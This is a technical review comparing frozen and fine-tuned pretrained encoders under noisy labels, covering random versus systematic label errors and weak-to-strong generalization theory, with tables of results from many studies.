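If a frozen encoder's features leave out a distinction that the task needs, such as a slight difference in texture between two skin lesions, no head can recover it, however robust it is to label noise. Fine-tuning can recover the distinction because it changes the features. With correct labels, fine-tuning usually helps, as it did for every encoder that Zhu and colleagues tried.

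Some researchers therefore use pretraining only to get good starting weights. They then train the whole network on the noisy labels, usually with some protection against the errors, because a ResNet-50 encoder has about 23 million weights and can memorise wrong labels.

### Better starting weights

Ghosh and Lan (2021) asked in *Contrastive Learning Improves Model Robustness Under Label Noise* why simple noise-robust methods did so much worse than methods like DivideMix. They guessed that poor features hurt the simple methods more than the wrong labels did. To test this, they trained a ResNet-50 with SimCLR on the CIFAR images, added a linear head, and fine-tuned the whole network on noisy labels for 120 epochs.

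They tried three training methods: ordinary cross-entropy, generalised cross-entropy and Meta-Weight-Net. Generalised cross-entropy is the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the training label. It approaches ordinary cross-entropy as q approaches 0 and is the mean absolute error at q = 1. With q = 0.66, a label assigned a probability of 1% has a loss of 1.44, compared with 4.6 under cross-entropy, so a wrong label has less influence on training. Meta-Weight-Net uses a small set of correctly labelled images to learn how much each training example should count.

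The gains were largest under heavy noise. On CIFAR-100 with 90% symmetric noise, fine-tuning with ordinary cross-entropy reached 52.1% accuracy, compared with 31.5% for DivideMix trained from random weights. With class-dependent noise, though, none of the three beat the best earlier methods.

Ghosh and Lan had no frozen baseline, but Zhang and Yao's plain classifier is a close match. Both studies used a ResNet-50 pretrained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and drew replacement labels from all ten classes. The table compares their results.

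| Nominal symmetric noise on CIFAR-10 | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder, plain classifier (Zhang and Yao) | 91.8 | 91.7 | 90.8 | 89.1 |
| Fine-tuned, cross-entropy | 93.3 | 92.0 | 88.8 | 82.9 |
| Fine-tuned, generalised cross-entropy | 94.0 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 88.5 |
| Fine-tuned, Meta-Weight-Net | 93.9 | 92.9 | 91.5 | 90.2 |

Plain fine-tuning beat the frozen classifier at 20% label noise, matched it at 50% and was six points behind at 90%. With a robust loss, fine-tuning stayed ahead until about 80% noise. Meta-Weight-Net stayed ahead throughout, but it used correct labels that the frozen classifier didn't have. The two encoders come from separate training runs, so a one-point difference means little, but plain fine-tuning declined by much more than that.

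### Contrast to Divide

*Contrast to Divide* (Zheltonozhskii, Baskin and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to the stronger methods, such as DivideMix. These methods begin with a warm-up, a few epochs of ordinary training on all the noisy labels. The warm-up has to produce decent features and leave wrong labels with clearly higher losses than right ones, so that the method can then sort them. In a network that starts from random weights, both the features and the gap in losses improve for a while, then get worse as the network memorises the noisy labels. Identifying the peak requires correct labels, and under heavy noise even the peak is poor.

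Their remedy is to train the encoder with SimCLR on the images of the noisy dataset before the warm-up starts. Five epochs of warm-up were then enough on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where DivideMix had used 10 and 30. With the same network, this pretraining raised DivideMix's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 31.5% to 58.7% at 90% symmetric noise, but only from 77.3% to 78.7% at 20%.

Much of the gain at the highest noise rates came from the pretrained starting weights alone. Zheltonozhskii and colleagues also fine-tuned the pretrained network with cross-entropy and mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images. At 90% noise on CIFAR-100, this simple method scored 55.5%, about the same as the 55.1% scored by ELR+, an extended version of early-learning regularisation, when it started from the same weights. At 50% noise, ELR+ scored seven points higher, so sorting and correcting labels helped mostly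 at moderate noise rates.

Another experiment measured how much accuracy is lost by not knowing which labels are wrong. In it, MixMatch, a semi-supervised method, received only the correct labels and treated all other images as unlabelled. Starting from SimCLR weights, it scored 71.9% when 80% of the labels were missing and 66.1% when 90% were. DivideMix, which had to identify the wrong labels itself, scored 71.7% and 64.3% at the matching noise rates.

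Starting from ImageNet weights had mixed results. It cut ELR+'s accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 60.8% to 48.6% at 80% noise, and it made DivideMix fail almost as soon as the warm-up ended, because correctly and incorrectly labeled examples then had nearly the same losses. Ghosh and Lan saw the opposite with Meta-Weight-Net, which scored 71.3% from ImageNet weights and 64.1% from SimCLR weights at the same noise rate. Many ImageNet classes overlap with CIFAR's, which may have helped, but that doesn't explain why the other methods did worse.

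On Clothing1M, whose labels have real errors, the starting weights made little difference to the best methods. ELR+ scored 74.6% with SimCLR weights and 74.8% with ImageNet weights. With ordinary cross-entropy, SimCLR weights were about three points better.

### Frozen and fine-tuned versions of one encoder

Neither of these projects shows whether the encoder should move, because neither kept one still. Nodet and colleagues did. They took Ghosh and Lan's SimCLR encoder, put a single linear layer on it, and trained with six noise-robust methods, first with the encoder frozen and then with its weights free to change. Besides generalised cross-entropy and Meta-Weight-Net, the methods were:

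- Dynamic importance reweighting, which weights the training examples so that together they resemble a small set of correctly labelled ones.
- Co-learning, which trains two branches of one network and treats disagreement between them as a sign of a wrong label.
- Forward correction, which estimates the noise transition matrix from the noisy data and builds it into the loss.
- Gold loss correction, which estimates the matrix from correctly labelled images.

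Three of the methods received correct labels for 2% of the training data, and co-learning received the true noise rate. These methods therefore account for label noise. The comparison does not include plain cross-entropy.

On CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise, co-learning reached 89.9% accuracy with the encoder frozen and 93.6% with fine-tuning. Its original developers had reported 49.2% for training from scratch. The table gives the CIFAR-100 results, with the frozen score first.

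| Method | Correct labels | 80% symmetric | 95% symmetric | 40% class-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic importance reweighting | 65.6 / 73.8 | 59.0 / 70.2 | 42.5 / 50.4 | 49.0 / 62.8 |
| Co-learning | 65.8 / 73.7 | 62.3 / 73.2 | 57.0 / 62.0 | 58.6 / 70.3 |
| Forward correction | 66.5 / 69.8 | 54.5 / 66.9 | 50.8 / 57.0 | 56.5 / 66.2 |
| Gold loss correction | 58.5 / 69.7 | 41.6 / 50.4 | 35.3 / 18.7 | 50.3 / 62.3 |
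| Meta-Weight-Net | 66.6 / 75.4 | 63.7 / 64.0 | 49.5 / 44.9 | 54.5 / 64.9 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 63.5 / 75.4 | 55.7 / 63.3 | 49.9 / 45.7 | 48.3 / 59.3 |

The two datasets give 100 comparisons between frozen and fine-tuned encoders with the same method and the same noise. Fine-tuning did better in 92 of them and tied in one. The frozen encoder did better in the other seven, all at nominal symmetric noise rates of 90% or 95%. With co-learning, reweighting and forward correction, fine-tuning did better at every rate. Nodet and colleagues are more cautious in their text, claiming a consistent advantage for fine-tuning only below 80% symmetric and 40% class-dependent noise.

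Even at a nominal noise rate of 95%, a classifier trained on frozen features with generalised cross-entropy scored 89.1% on CIFAR-10. Some replacement labels match the originals, so only about 85.5% of the labels are wrong, which leaves a relative signal strength of 0.05.

Much of fine-tuning's advantage is present even without label noise. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning improved co-learning by 7.9 points with correct labels and by 10.9 points at 80% noise. Nodet and colleagues suspect that their linear head underfits because it has too few weights to make full use of even good features. They suggest that a head with a hidden layer might match fine-tuning at low noise rates, but they did not test one.

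The quality of the encoder matters too. A linear head trained on frozen DINOv2 features with the human labels of CIFAR-100N scored 83.2%, higher than any fine-tuned result in the table. DINOv2 was pretrained on far more images, so this doesn't show that freezing is better, but it suggests that a better encoder would already have supplied much of the information that fine-tuning added here.

In Nodet and colleagues' own comparison on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise, three of the five methods with published results did better trained from scratch than on frozen features. Gold loss correction, for example, scored 95.0% from scratch and 89.7% on frozen features. This contradicts their claim that frozen features beat training from scratch as soon as the labels contain any noise. From 80% noise upwards, the frozen encoder usually scored far higher. The scores for training from scratch come from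 other papers that used other networks, so small differences are weak evidence.

### Probe, clean the data, then fine-tune

If fine-tuning helps at low noise rates and hurts at high ones, the obvious difficulty is that people with a noisy dataset rarely know its rate. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Robustness under Noisy Labels*, designed a method called TURN that starts cautiously and lets the encoder learn only from labels that look right. It works as follows:

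1. Run each image through the frozen encoder once and store the features. Train a linear head on them for 20 epochs with generalised cross-entropy.
2. Compute the loss of every training example. Within each class, fit a mixture of two bell curves to the losses, and keep the examples that belong to the low-loss curve with a probability above 0.6.
3. Find the class with the fewest examples left, and draw that number at random from every class.
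4. Fine-tune the whole network on the selected examples for one epoch with ordinary cross-entropy. Then return to the second step with the updated network, for four epochs in all.

The balancing in the third step suits CIFAR-100, where every class has 500 training images. On skin images it could discard much of the useful data, because a rare diagnosis with ten credible examples would limit every other diagnosis to ten.

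Ahn and colleagues tested six pretrained encoders on CIFAR-100. The table shows results for four of them under symmetric label noise. The probe and plain fine-tuning both use cross-entropy. MAE is an encoder pretrained to fill in missing parts of images.

| Encoder | 60%: probe | 60%: fine-tuned | 60%: TURN | 90%: probe | 90%: fine-tuned | 90%: TURN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, trained on labelled images | 81.2 | 88.5 | 90.6 | 64.2 | 62.3 | 84.4 |
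| CLIP | 74.2 | 80.2 | 84.1 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 72.6 |
| MAE | 48.3 | 60.2 | 64.3 | 20.3 | 7.6 | 28.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 67.2 | 66.1 | 73.3 | 49.2 | 0.8 | 59.6 |

At 60% noise, plain fine-tuning beat the probe for five of the six encoders. At 90%, the probe beat fine-tuning for five, often by a wide margin. Under 40% instance-dependent noise, fine-tuning did better for four. TURN had the highest accuracy for every encoder under all four kinds of noise tested.

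TURN's lead over the best probes was smaller than it appears in the table. For ViT-B/16 at 90% noise, a probe trained with generalised cross-entropy reached 81.2%, so the robust loss accounts for 17 points of TURN's 20-point lead over the plain probe. Cleaning the data and fine-tuning added the other three.

In an ablation at 90% noise, ViT-B/16 scored 45.9% when Ahn and colleagues skipped the cleaning and fine-tuned straight after the probe, far below the probe alone. It scored 45.5% when they kept the cleaning but skipped the probe. Cleaning once after the probe gave 83.0%, and repeating it before every epoch gave 83.3%. The repetition helped CLIP more, raising its accuracy from 60.8% to 72.2%. The head therefore has to learn to identify suspect labels before fine-tuning changes the encoder.

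Their results on real label errors are harder to interpret. On Clothing1M, fine-tuning beat the cross-entropy probe for all five encoders, but the probe scored only 5–7% with three of them. Guessing among the 14 clothing classes gives about 7%, so those probes had probably failed to train. On WebVision, where each image's label comes from the search term that found it, the probe beat plain fine-tuning for four of the five encoders. But the search terms were the names of ImageNet classes, which some of the encoders had already learned from correct labels.

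### Pretraining on the target images, then ordinary training

Szczeinca and colleagues (first posted November 2025) tested fine-tuning without special methods for handling label noise. They pretrained a ResNet-18 on the unlabelled CIFAR images for 100 epochs, then fine-tuned it with an ordinary loss for ten epochs, about as long as a network can train on the correct labels before it overfits. Compared with training from scratch, SimCLR pretraining raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 83.3% to 88.6% with correct labels, from 73.0% to 82.8% with 40% symmetric noise, and from 27.3% to 57.2% with 80% symmetric noise. The gains were smaller with human labelling errors, at six points on the noisier CIFAR-10N labels and just under four on CIFAR-100N.

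Pretrained networks also overfitted more slowly during 100 epochs of fine-tuning. ImageNet weights did about as well as SimCLR weights at low noise rates, but at 80% noise the ImageNet weights scored only 33.7%.

These results show that pretraining helps a network that later trains on noisy labels, but not that the encoder should train on them. At the same 80% noise rate, Zhu and colleagues' plain linear head on SimCLR features scored 89.1%, 32 points above the fine-tuned network. The comparison isn't exact because their encoder was larger, but the gap was only four points when the labels were correct.

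Szczeinca and colleagues directly compared a linear probe with full fine-tuning on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images with land-use labels. Both methods started from the same DINOv2 weights.

| Training on EuroSAT | Correct labels | 20% symmetric | 40% symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 weights, linear probe | 94.4 | 93.6 | 92.6 |
| DINOv2 weights, fine-tuned | 96.8 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Best encoder pretrained on EuroSAT itself, fine-tuned | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.2 |

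Fine-tuning's lead shrank from 2.3 points to 0.4, which is smaller than the variation between runs. An encoder pretrained on EuroSAT's own images without labels performed best at every noise rate. It lost only 1.4 points at 40% noise, even though it was fine-tuned without noise correction. At one point the paper says the supervised training took place on the test set, presumably a slip for the training set.

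### Which comparisons are like for like

To isolate the effect of freezing, an experiment has to compare frozen and fine-tuned encoders with the same pretrained weights, the same head and equally careful tuning. Ghosh and Lan's results and *Contrast to Divide* don't isolate this effect because they lack a frozen version.

Nodet and colleagues come closest to a like-for-like comparison. For the four methods they fine-tuned themselves, the frozen and fine-tuned versions share the SimCLR weights, the linear head and the optimiser settings. They copied the fine-tuned scores for Meta-Weight-Net and generalised cross-entropy from Ghosh and Lan's tables, although their text credits all the fine-tuned results to that source. The copied scores start from the same weights but come from a different training run with its own settings. Freezing beats fine-tuning in seven comparisons, and five of them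 involve these two methods, so the mismatch in training may explain part of freezing's apparent advantage at extreme noise.

Identical settings also do not guarantee equal tuning. Nodet and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 and one fixed weight penalty throughout, and values that work well for 23 million weights may not work well for a linear layer.

Ahn and colleagues also kept the encoder and the linear head the same, and they tuned the settings for each encoder. But they trained probes for 20 epochs and whole networks for only five. Because of the computation required, they ran the strongest rival methods, DivideMix and UNICON (which also sorts labels), only as probes. Some baselines also clearly failed. Generalised cross-entropy scored about 1% on CIFAR-100, which is chance level, for most encoders under instance-dependent noise.

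Zhu and colleagues started both versions from the same encoder and the same trained head, and plain fine-tuning usually did worse under human errors. Their result is compatible with that of Nodet and colleagues, which concerns fine-tuning with protection against label noise. None of these studies compares a well-tuned robust head on DINOv2 features with robust fine-tuning of DINOv2 on the same human errors. That comparison would address the dispute more directly than the existing results.

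### What wrong labels do to a trainable encoder

Experiments on language models show clearly what can go wrong. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), researchers flipped some of the positive and negative labels in a set of reviews, then fine-tuned three models on the reviews.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Correct labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
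| GPT-2 | 0.1 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 70.0 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.1 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

With 40% of the labels flipped, Qwen2 was 12 points worse than before fine-tuning. The labels still carried information, because the right label was the more common one for every kind of review, with a relative signal strength of 0.2. Llama-2 did better with 30% of the labels flipped than with none, which suggests that single runs vary by a few points.

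The researchers updated all the weights only in GPT-2. For the other two models, they trained adapters, small sets of new weights that modify the layers while the original weights stay fixed. Keeping the pretrained weights fixed gives little protection against memorisation if other trainable weights can change the features. With adapters, GPT-2 scored 73.9% at 40% noise, slightly below the 75.5% from full fine-tuning, although the paper cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues that found adapters more robust than full fine-tuning.

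To locate the damage, the study compared each layer of a model trained on flipped labels with the same layer of a model trained on correct ones. It used centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two networks place the same inputs in similar positions relative to one another. The early layers remained similar, and the differences were generally concentrated in later layers, which hold most of the information about the task and which a classifier head would take as input. The study did not test a head on a frozen model, so it measures the harm of fine-tuning on bad labels but not how much of that harm freezing would avoid.

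A fixed representation doesn't guarantee robustness either. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) compares two models trained on the same 2,818 examples with the same corrupted labels. One is Laya, a fine-tuned text encoder with about 395 million weights that picks an answer from a list, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. The other is logistic regression on counts of words and character sequences, which don't depend on the labels.

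| Labels corrupted | Points lost by fine-tuned Laya | Points lost by logistic regression on counts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| 40% symmetric | 8.7 | 19.5 |
| 20%, each answer swapped for its likeliest confusion | 7.4 | 10.1 |

The classifier on fixed features lost more every time. It had a weak penalty on large weights (C = 10), and Wang and Zhang's results suggest that a tuned penalty would have recovered some of the loss. Khan and Misri ran each noisy setting only once for Laya, and a language model wrote both the texts and the labels. They also found that Laya's average confidence was 6.6 points higher than its accuracy with correct labels and 24.3 points lower with 40% noise, which matters to anyone who uses the probabilities to decide which cases to send to a person.

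The encoder that performs best before label noise is added can also lose the most once it is. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) compared DINOv3 with its predecessor, DINOv2, and with ImageNet weights. In one experiment they corrupted the labels of 15,000 chest X-rays with symmetric noise. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with a finding above a random image without it, where 50 percent is chance.

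| Starting weights | Correct labels | 40% noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 90.3 | 77.9 | 12.4 |
| DINOv2 | 89.0 | 80.3 | 8.7 |
| ImageNet | 86.4 | 80.7 | 5.6 |

The encoders were almost certainly not frozen, because their scores with correct labels are within 0.1 points of those of the fully fine-tuned models in the main experiments. The drop therefore reflects the effect of noisy training on the encoder and head together, and does not show that DINOv3's frozen features are fragile. For one finding, atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), DINOv3 lost 33.9 points and the ImageNet model only 1.2.

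Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested a much larger, frozen version of DINOv3, with seven billion weights, on the same X-rays, but only with correct labels. It scored 86.8, behind the best fine-tuned model at 90.5. If training its head on 40% noisy labels had lowered its score by less than six points, it would have beaten all three fine-tuned models at that noise level.

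## Random errors and systematic errors

Symmetric noise is the easiest kind of label noise for a classifier to learn despite, because the wrong labels for each class are spread across the other classes. At the same error rate, accuracy falls far more when annotators all make the same mistake.

### One error rate, several outcomes

Suppose annotators mislabel 40% of the clear cat photographs in a ten-class dataset. The share labeled "cat" exceeds the share with the next most common label by 0.556 if the errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, but by only 0.2 if every error is "dog". For clear photographs this difference is the relative signal strength, so reaching the same error bound takes about eight times as much data when every error is "dog".

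Errors can also spread over a few similar classes. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong and the errors are split equally among s similar classes, the correct label's share exceeds each wrong label's share by 1 − ε − ε/s. This margin falls to zero when ε reaches s/(s + 1).

| Look-alike classes sharing the errors | Lead of the right label with 40% wrong | Data for the same bound | Error rate at which the lead disappears |
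|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 25× | 50% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 6.3× | 67% |
| 3 | 0.47 | 4.6× | 75% |
| 9 (symmetric noise) | 0.56 | 3.2× | 90% |

Above the rate in the last column, the most common label is wrong, and a larger training set only makes the head predict that wrong label more consistently. Correcting this requires information beyond the noisy labels, such as the true transition matrix or some correctly labelled pictures.

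In these examples, chance decides which cats get the wrong label. Now suppose 40% of cats are blurred, and annotators label every blurred cat "dog" and every sharp cat correctly. Averaged over all cats, the transition matrix still has 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", but the relative signal strength is 1 for sharp cats and 0 for blurred ones. If the features separate blurred cats from sharp ones, a head that fits the labels well will misclassify the blurred 40%, however much data it has. If they don't, the cats effectively form a single group labeled mostly "cat", and the head may classify all of them correctly.

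The ridge formula for a linear head shows why more data helps with random label errors but not with systematic ones. With d features and n training images, a head trained without a weight penalty fits a share d/n of the random errors, so ten times as many images cut that share to a tenth. If the errors are a linear function of the features, the head fits all of them at any sample size. A penalty on large weights removes these errors only if they lie along directions in which the features vary little.

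### Pretraining and confusable diagnoses

Khanal, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *How does self-supervised pretraining improve robustness against noisy labels*, tested how much the benefit of pretraining depends on the kind of noise. They pretrained a ResNet-18 with eight self-supervised methods on each of five medical image datasets, then trained the whole network on noisy labels with Co-Teaching or DivideMix. Symmetric noise rates ranged from 50% to 80%, and class-dependent rates from 30% to 70%.

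In theory, with nine classes and symmetric noise, the correct label should remain the most common until 89% of labels are wrong, but networks trained from scratch lost accuracy well before that. Khanal and colleagues suspected that the noisy labels were damaging the features. Under symmetric noise, contrastive pretraining, such as SimCLR, gave the best results on nearly every dataset. Pretraining on image generation did worse than no pretraining.

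With class-dependent noise, pretraining helped much less. Good features can bring a network's performance up to the limit set by the labels, but they can't change which label is most common. In the chest X-ray dataset, the noise only swapped COVID-19 with other lung infections, so the wrong label was more common than the right one at noise rates above 50%, including the tested rates of 60% and 70%.

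The exception was DermNet, a set of photographs of 23 skin conditions, where pretraining still gave a clear improvement. The conditions were divided into groups of 4, 7 and 12, and errors were spread evenly within each group. The correct label therefore remained the most common one for each condition until the error rate reached at least 75%, which is higher than any rate Khanal and colleagues tested. They also attribute the exception to this wide spread of errors. But it can't be the only factor, because the fetal ultrasound dataset has the same 75% limit and they don't report a similar benefit there.

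Khanal and colleagues used ChatGPT to group similar skin conditions and tissue types, but doctors may confuse them in other ways. They froze most of the encoder only in the symmetric-noise experiments, so the results don't show how a mostly frozen encoder handles mistakes between similar classes. Under symmetric noise, the mostly frozen encoder did worse than a fully trainable one on every dataset.

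### BERT with random flips and keyword labels

The contrast is sharper in text classification. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022), Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a widely used pretrained text encoder, on noisy labels without any correction. In one set of experiments, they randomly flipped labels in AG-News, a dataset with 108,000 training articles on four topics. In another, they used Hausa and Yorùbá news titles labeled by keyword rules. For example, a title was labeled "Africa" if it named an African country or capital.

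The table gives accuracy on correct test labels. "Early stopping" means the step that scored best on noisy validation labels, and "full training" means training until the loss stopped falling. The signal strength of the keyword labels varies by title.

| Training labels | Share wrong | Relative signal strength | Early stopping | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, correct | 0% | 1 | 94.4 | 94.1 |
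| AG-News, errors to one class | 20% | 0.60 | 93.8 | 90.5 |
| AG-News, symmetric | 40% | 0.47 | 92.4 | 84.5 |
| AG-News, errors to one class | 40% | 0.20 | 92.3 | 76.1 |
| AG-News, symmetric | 60% | 0.20 | 89.5 | 61.6 |
| AG-News, errors to one class | 45% | 0.10 | 88.9 | 64.7 |
| AG-News, symmetric | 70% | 0.07 | 85.5 | 43.8 |
| Yorùbá, correct | 0% | 1 | 74.5 | 74.1 |
| Yorùbá, keyword rules | 33% | varies | 64.7 | 63.9 |
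| Hausa, correct | 0% | 1 | 83.6 | 83.0 |
| Hausa, keyword rules | 50% | varies | 47.0 | 47.0 |

On AG-News, accuracy with early stopping decreased as signal strength decreased. Symmetric noise at 60% reduced accuracy about as much as 45% noise that flipped labels to a single class. Even with 70% of the labels wrong, BERT lost only nine points, but on Hausa it lost almost 37 points with keyword labels that had a 50% error rate.

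Early stopping improved results by 42 points on AG-News at 70% noise but did not help on Hausa. BERT apparently learned the keyword errors in Hausa as quickly as the correct labels, so no stopping point separated the two. The training losses fit this explanation. Wrong labels had clearly higher losses than right ones when labels were flipped at random, but the losses were much harder to tell apart when labels came from keywords.

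Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues also gave BERT the true transition matrix of each dataset. This raised accuracy on AG-News from 88.9% to 92.9% when 45% of labels had moved to one class, but on Hausa it changed accuracy from 47.0% to 46.6%. With enough data, the exact matrix can correct for errors that depend only on the true topic. Its failure on Hausa therefore suggests that the errors there depended on the words in each title, although 2,045 training titles may be too few. Co-Teaching did much worse on Hausa, at 31.7%.

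The Hausa result probably overstates how much the kind of error matters. Hausa has about a fiftieth as many training texts as AG-News, and the experiment had no control with random flips on Hausa at the same rate. Wrong labels also outnumbered right ones for one of the five topics, "nigeria", so even purely random errors with the same noise matrix would have misled a classifier on that topic.

### Errors that people make

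Errors in keyword labelling come from a rule. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Working with Label Errors in NLP*, studied human errors by building noisy text datasets from mistakes that crowd workers had made, such as tagging "advice" as a verb after confusing it with "advise". A random flip would assign a part of speech without regard to the word.

Language models fine-tuned on these labels began to reproduce the human errors when only 5–15% of the labels were wrong. Chong and colleagues generated the errors in three ways. Under the hardest, which they call Crowd Majority, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the share of wrong labels. With random flips, accuracy barely changed over the same range.

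Noisy test labels, like noisy validation labels, can raise the score of a model that has learned the annotators' mistakes. Under heavy Crowd Majority noise, measured accuracy was higher than true accuracy.

Noisy validation labels can also lead to choosing a worse model. On film reviews with 5% label noise, Chong and colleagues chose among 25 candidate models by their scores on noisy validation labels. The chosen model had a true accuracy of 94.2% and ranked tenth, while the best candidate had 95.8%. Rechecking the validation examples with the highest losses led them to choose a model with 95.1%.

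Training on the noisy labels updated the encoders of these models, as it did for BERT and the medical networks. Their performance losses therefore reflect both damage to the features and errors learned by the head. Experiments on labels from a weaker model isolate the head's errors.

### Linear heads trained on a weaker model's labels

A trained classifier's errors depend entirely on the input, so it makes the same mistake whenever it is given the same picture. These errors are therefore systematic, and another model can in principle learn to predict them.

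*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used such labels to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model, the weak supervisor, labeled the data, and a larger one, the student, trained on those labels. Most of the experiments fine-tuned the whole student. On language tasks, a GPT-4-level student trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy the student reached when trained on correct labels.

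Burns and colleagues also trained linear heads on frozen features. In one experiment, they used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label 40,000 ImageNet pictures. They trained linear probes on these labels, using frozen features from two encoders pretrained with DINO, a self-supervised method and the predecessor of DINOv2. They then tested the probes on another 10,000 pictures.

| | ResNet-50 encoder | ViT-B/8 encoder |
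|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's own accuracy | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| Probe trained on AlexNet's labels | 60.7 | 64.2 |
| Probe trained on correct labels | 63.7 | 74.9 |
| Share of the gap recovered | 57.8% | 41.5% |

Both probes were more accurate than the model that labelled their training data, so a head on good features corrects some systematic errors. The probe on the better encoder was more accurate than the other, but it lost 10.7 points compared with training on correct labels, while the other lost three.

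A smaller experiment controls the kind of error directly. Burns and colleagues took features of science questions from a mid-sized language model and trained the supervisor on only the first k of them. The student was a logistic regression on all the features, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly. They compared three sets of labels:

- With the supervisor's own labels, the student did little better than the supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right, which means that it had copied many of the errors.
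- With random flips at the same error rate, the student was much more accurate than its labels.
- With labels from a supervisor that used 300 features, plus added random flips, the student climbed back to roughly the accuracy of that supervisor and stopped there.

In the mixed case, the head removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones. These results are the clearest evidence that the kind of error matters more than the rate, because the first two cases had the same features, head and share of wrong labels.

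Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case of this with fine-tuned students by adding the supervisor's answer to every question, so that a student could imitate the supervisor by copying from the prompt. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. Adding a loss term that favors the student's own confident predictions recovered about 80% of the gap on the original tasks but only 4.6% on the modified ones.

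### Which errors a student copies

Theorists have since tried to explain why a student copies some of its supervisor's errors and corrects others. Their explanations differ in what keeps the student from imitating the supervisor perfectly. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts the earlier explanations into three groups, in which the student has more capacity, is regularised more heavily or differently, or stops training early.

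Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that the usual models of label noise don't fit a student trained on a weaker model's labels, because the errors in those labels aren't random. Their main condition, expansion, requires that wrongly labelled inputs have many correctly labelled neighbours. A student that gives neighbours the same prediction then can't fit the wrong labels without also misclassifying many correctly labelled inputs.

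Suppose a supervisor labels 20% of cats as dogs. Suppose also that any large fraction of the mislabelled cats has neighbours that make up at least half that fraction of the correctly labelled cats. If the student fit half of the mislabelled cats, it would agree with the supervisor on another 10% of all cats. But it would also have to misclassify their neighbours, which are at least a quarter of the correctly labelled cats, or 20% of all cats. Training therefore favours classifying all of them as cats. If the mislabelled cats sat in a cluster of their own, the student could fit them without misclassifying any correctly labelled cats.

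Which examples count as neighbours depends on the features. Lang and colleagues give the example of labelling a review as positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A classifier trained on word counts can reproduce this rule exactly by giving weight to only those two words, in which case it learns nothing else. A linear probe on sentence features from a pretrained encoder does better than the rule on the reviews the rule labels, and reasonably well on the rest.

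*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) analyses linear heads on fixed features. How far a student trained on a weaker supervisor's labels ends up from the same student trained on correct ones depends on how much the patterns missed by the supervisor's main feature directions overlap with those contained in the student's. The student copies errors in this overlap but not errors outside its main directions, even if it fits every training label. A label-free score based on the overlap closely tracked student performance in experiments with 150 small transformers and 52 language models.

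Squared error allows an exact statement. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, split a supervisor's error e into a part e∥ that a linear function of the student's features can represent and a part e⊥ that it can't. With unlimited data and no penalty,

$$\text{supervisor's error} = \|e_\parallel\|^2 + \|e_\perp\|^2, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + \|e_\parallel\|^2,$$

where A is the error that the student would have with correct labels. The student inherits e∥ in full and filters out e⊥, so it beats its supervisor exactly when ‖e⊥‖² is larger than A. Two sets of supervisors can therefore be equally accurate and differ in value. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in both cases, and the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

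They also prove that unlabelled data can't show which case applies. They construct two situations with the same inputs, supervisors and trained students but different correct answers. A student trained on a given supervisor's labels does better than that supervisor in one situation and worse in the other. Any method that doesn't use correct labels will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. This is a stronger version of the problem with noisy validation labels, and Li and Cai show that a modest number of correct labels can solve it.

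A student can sometimes avoid errors that it is able to represent. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies a linear student whose features include all the supervisor's features. The student fits every one of the supervisor's labels exactly, using the smallest possible weights. As the number of these labels grows, the student's accuracy rises from chance to nearly perfect, even though the supervisor is barely better than chance. This happens because the correct direction is strong in the student's features, and small weights favour strong directions.

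Wu and Sahai's result is compatible with Li and Cai's because it assumes the student always has more features than labels. With a fixed encoder, the labels would eventually outnumber the features as more were added, and a student that can represent the supervisor would then converge on it. Burns and colleagues make the same point about naive training on unlimited weak labels.

Training time also matters. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a small nonlinear student trained on labels from a linear supervisor. With plentiful data, the student reached almost zero test error while still disagreeing with many of the wrong labels. In simulations, its error rose back close to the supervisor's when it was trained until it fitted them all. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) quantifies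 the possible gain for students that train a linear layer on random features. In the best case, the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's. For other targets and stopping times, the gain is smaller or disappears.

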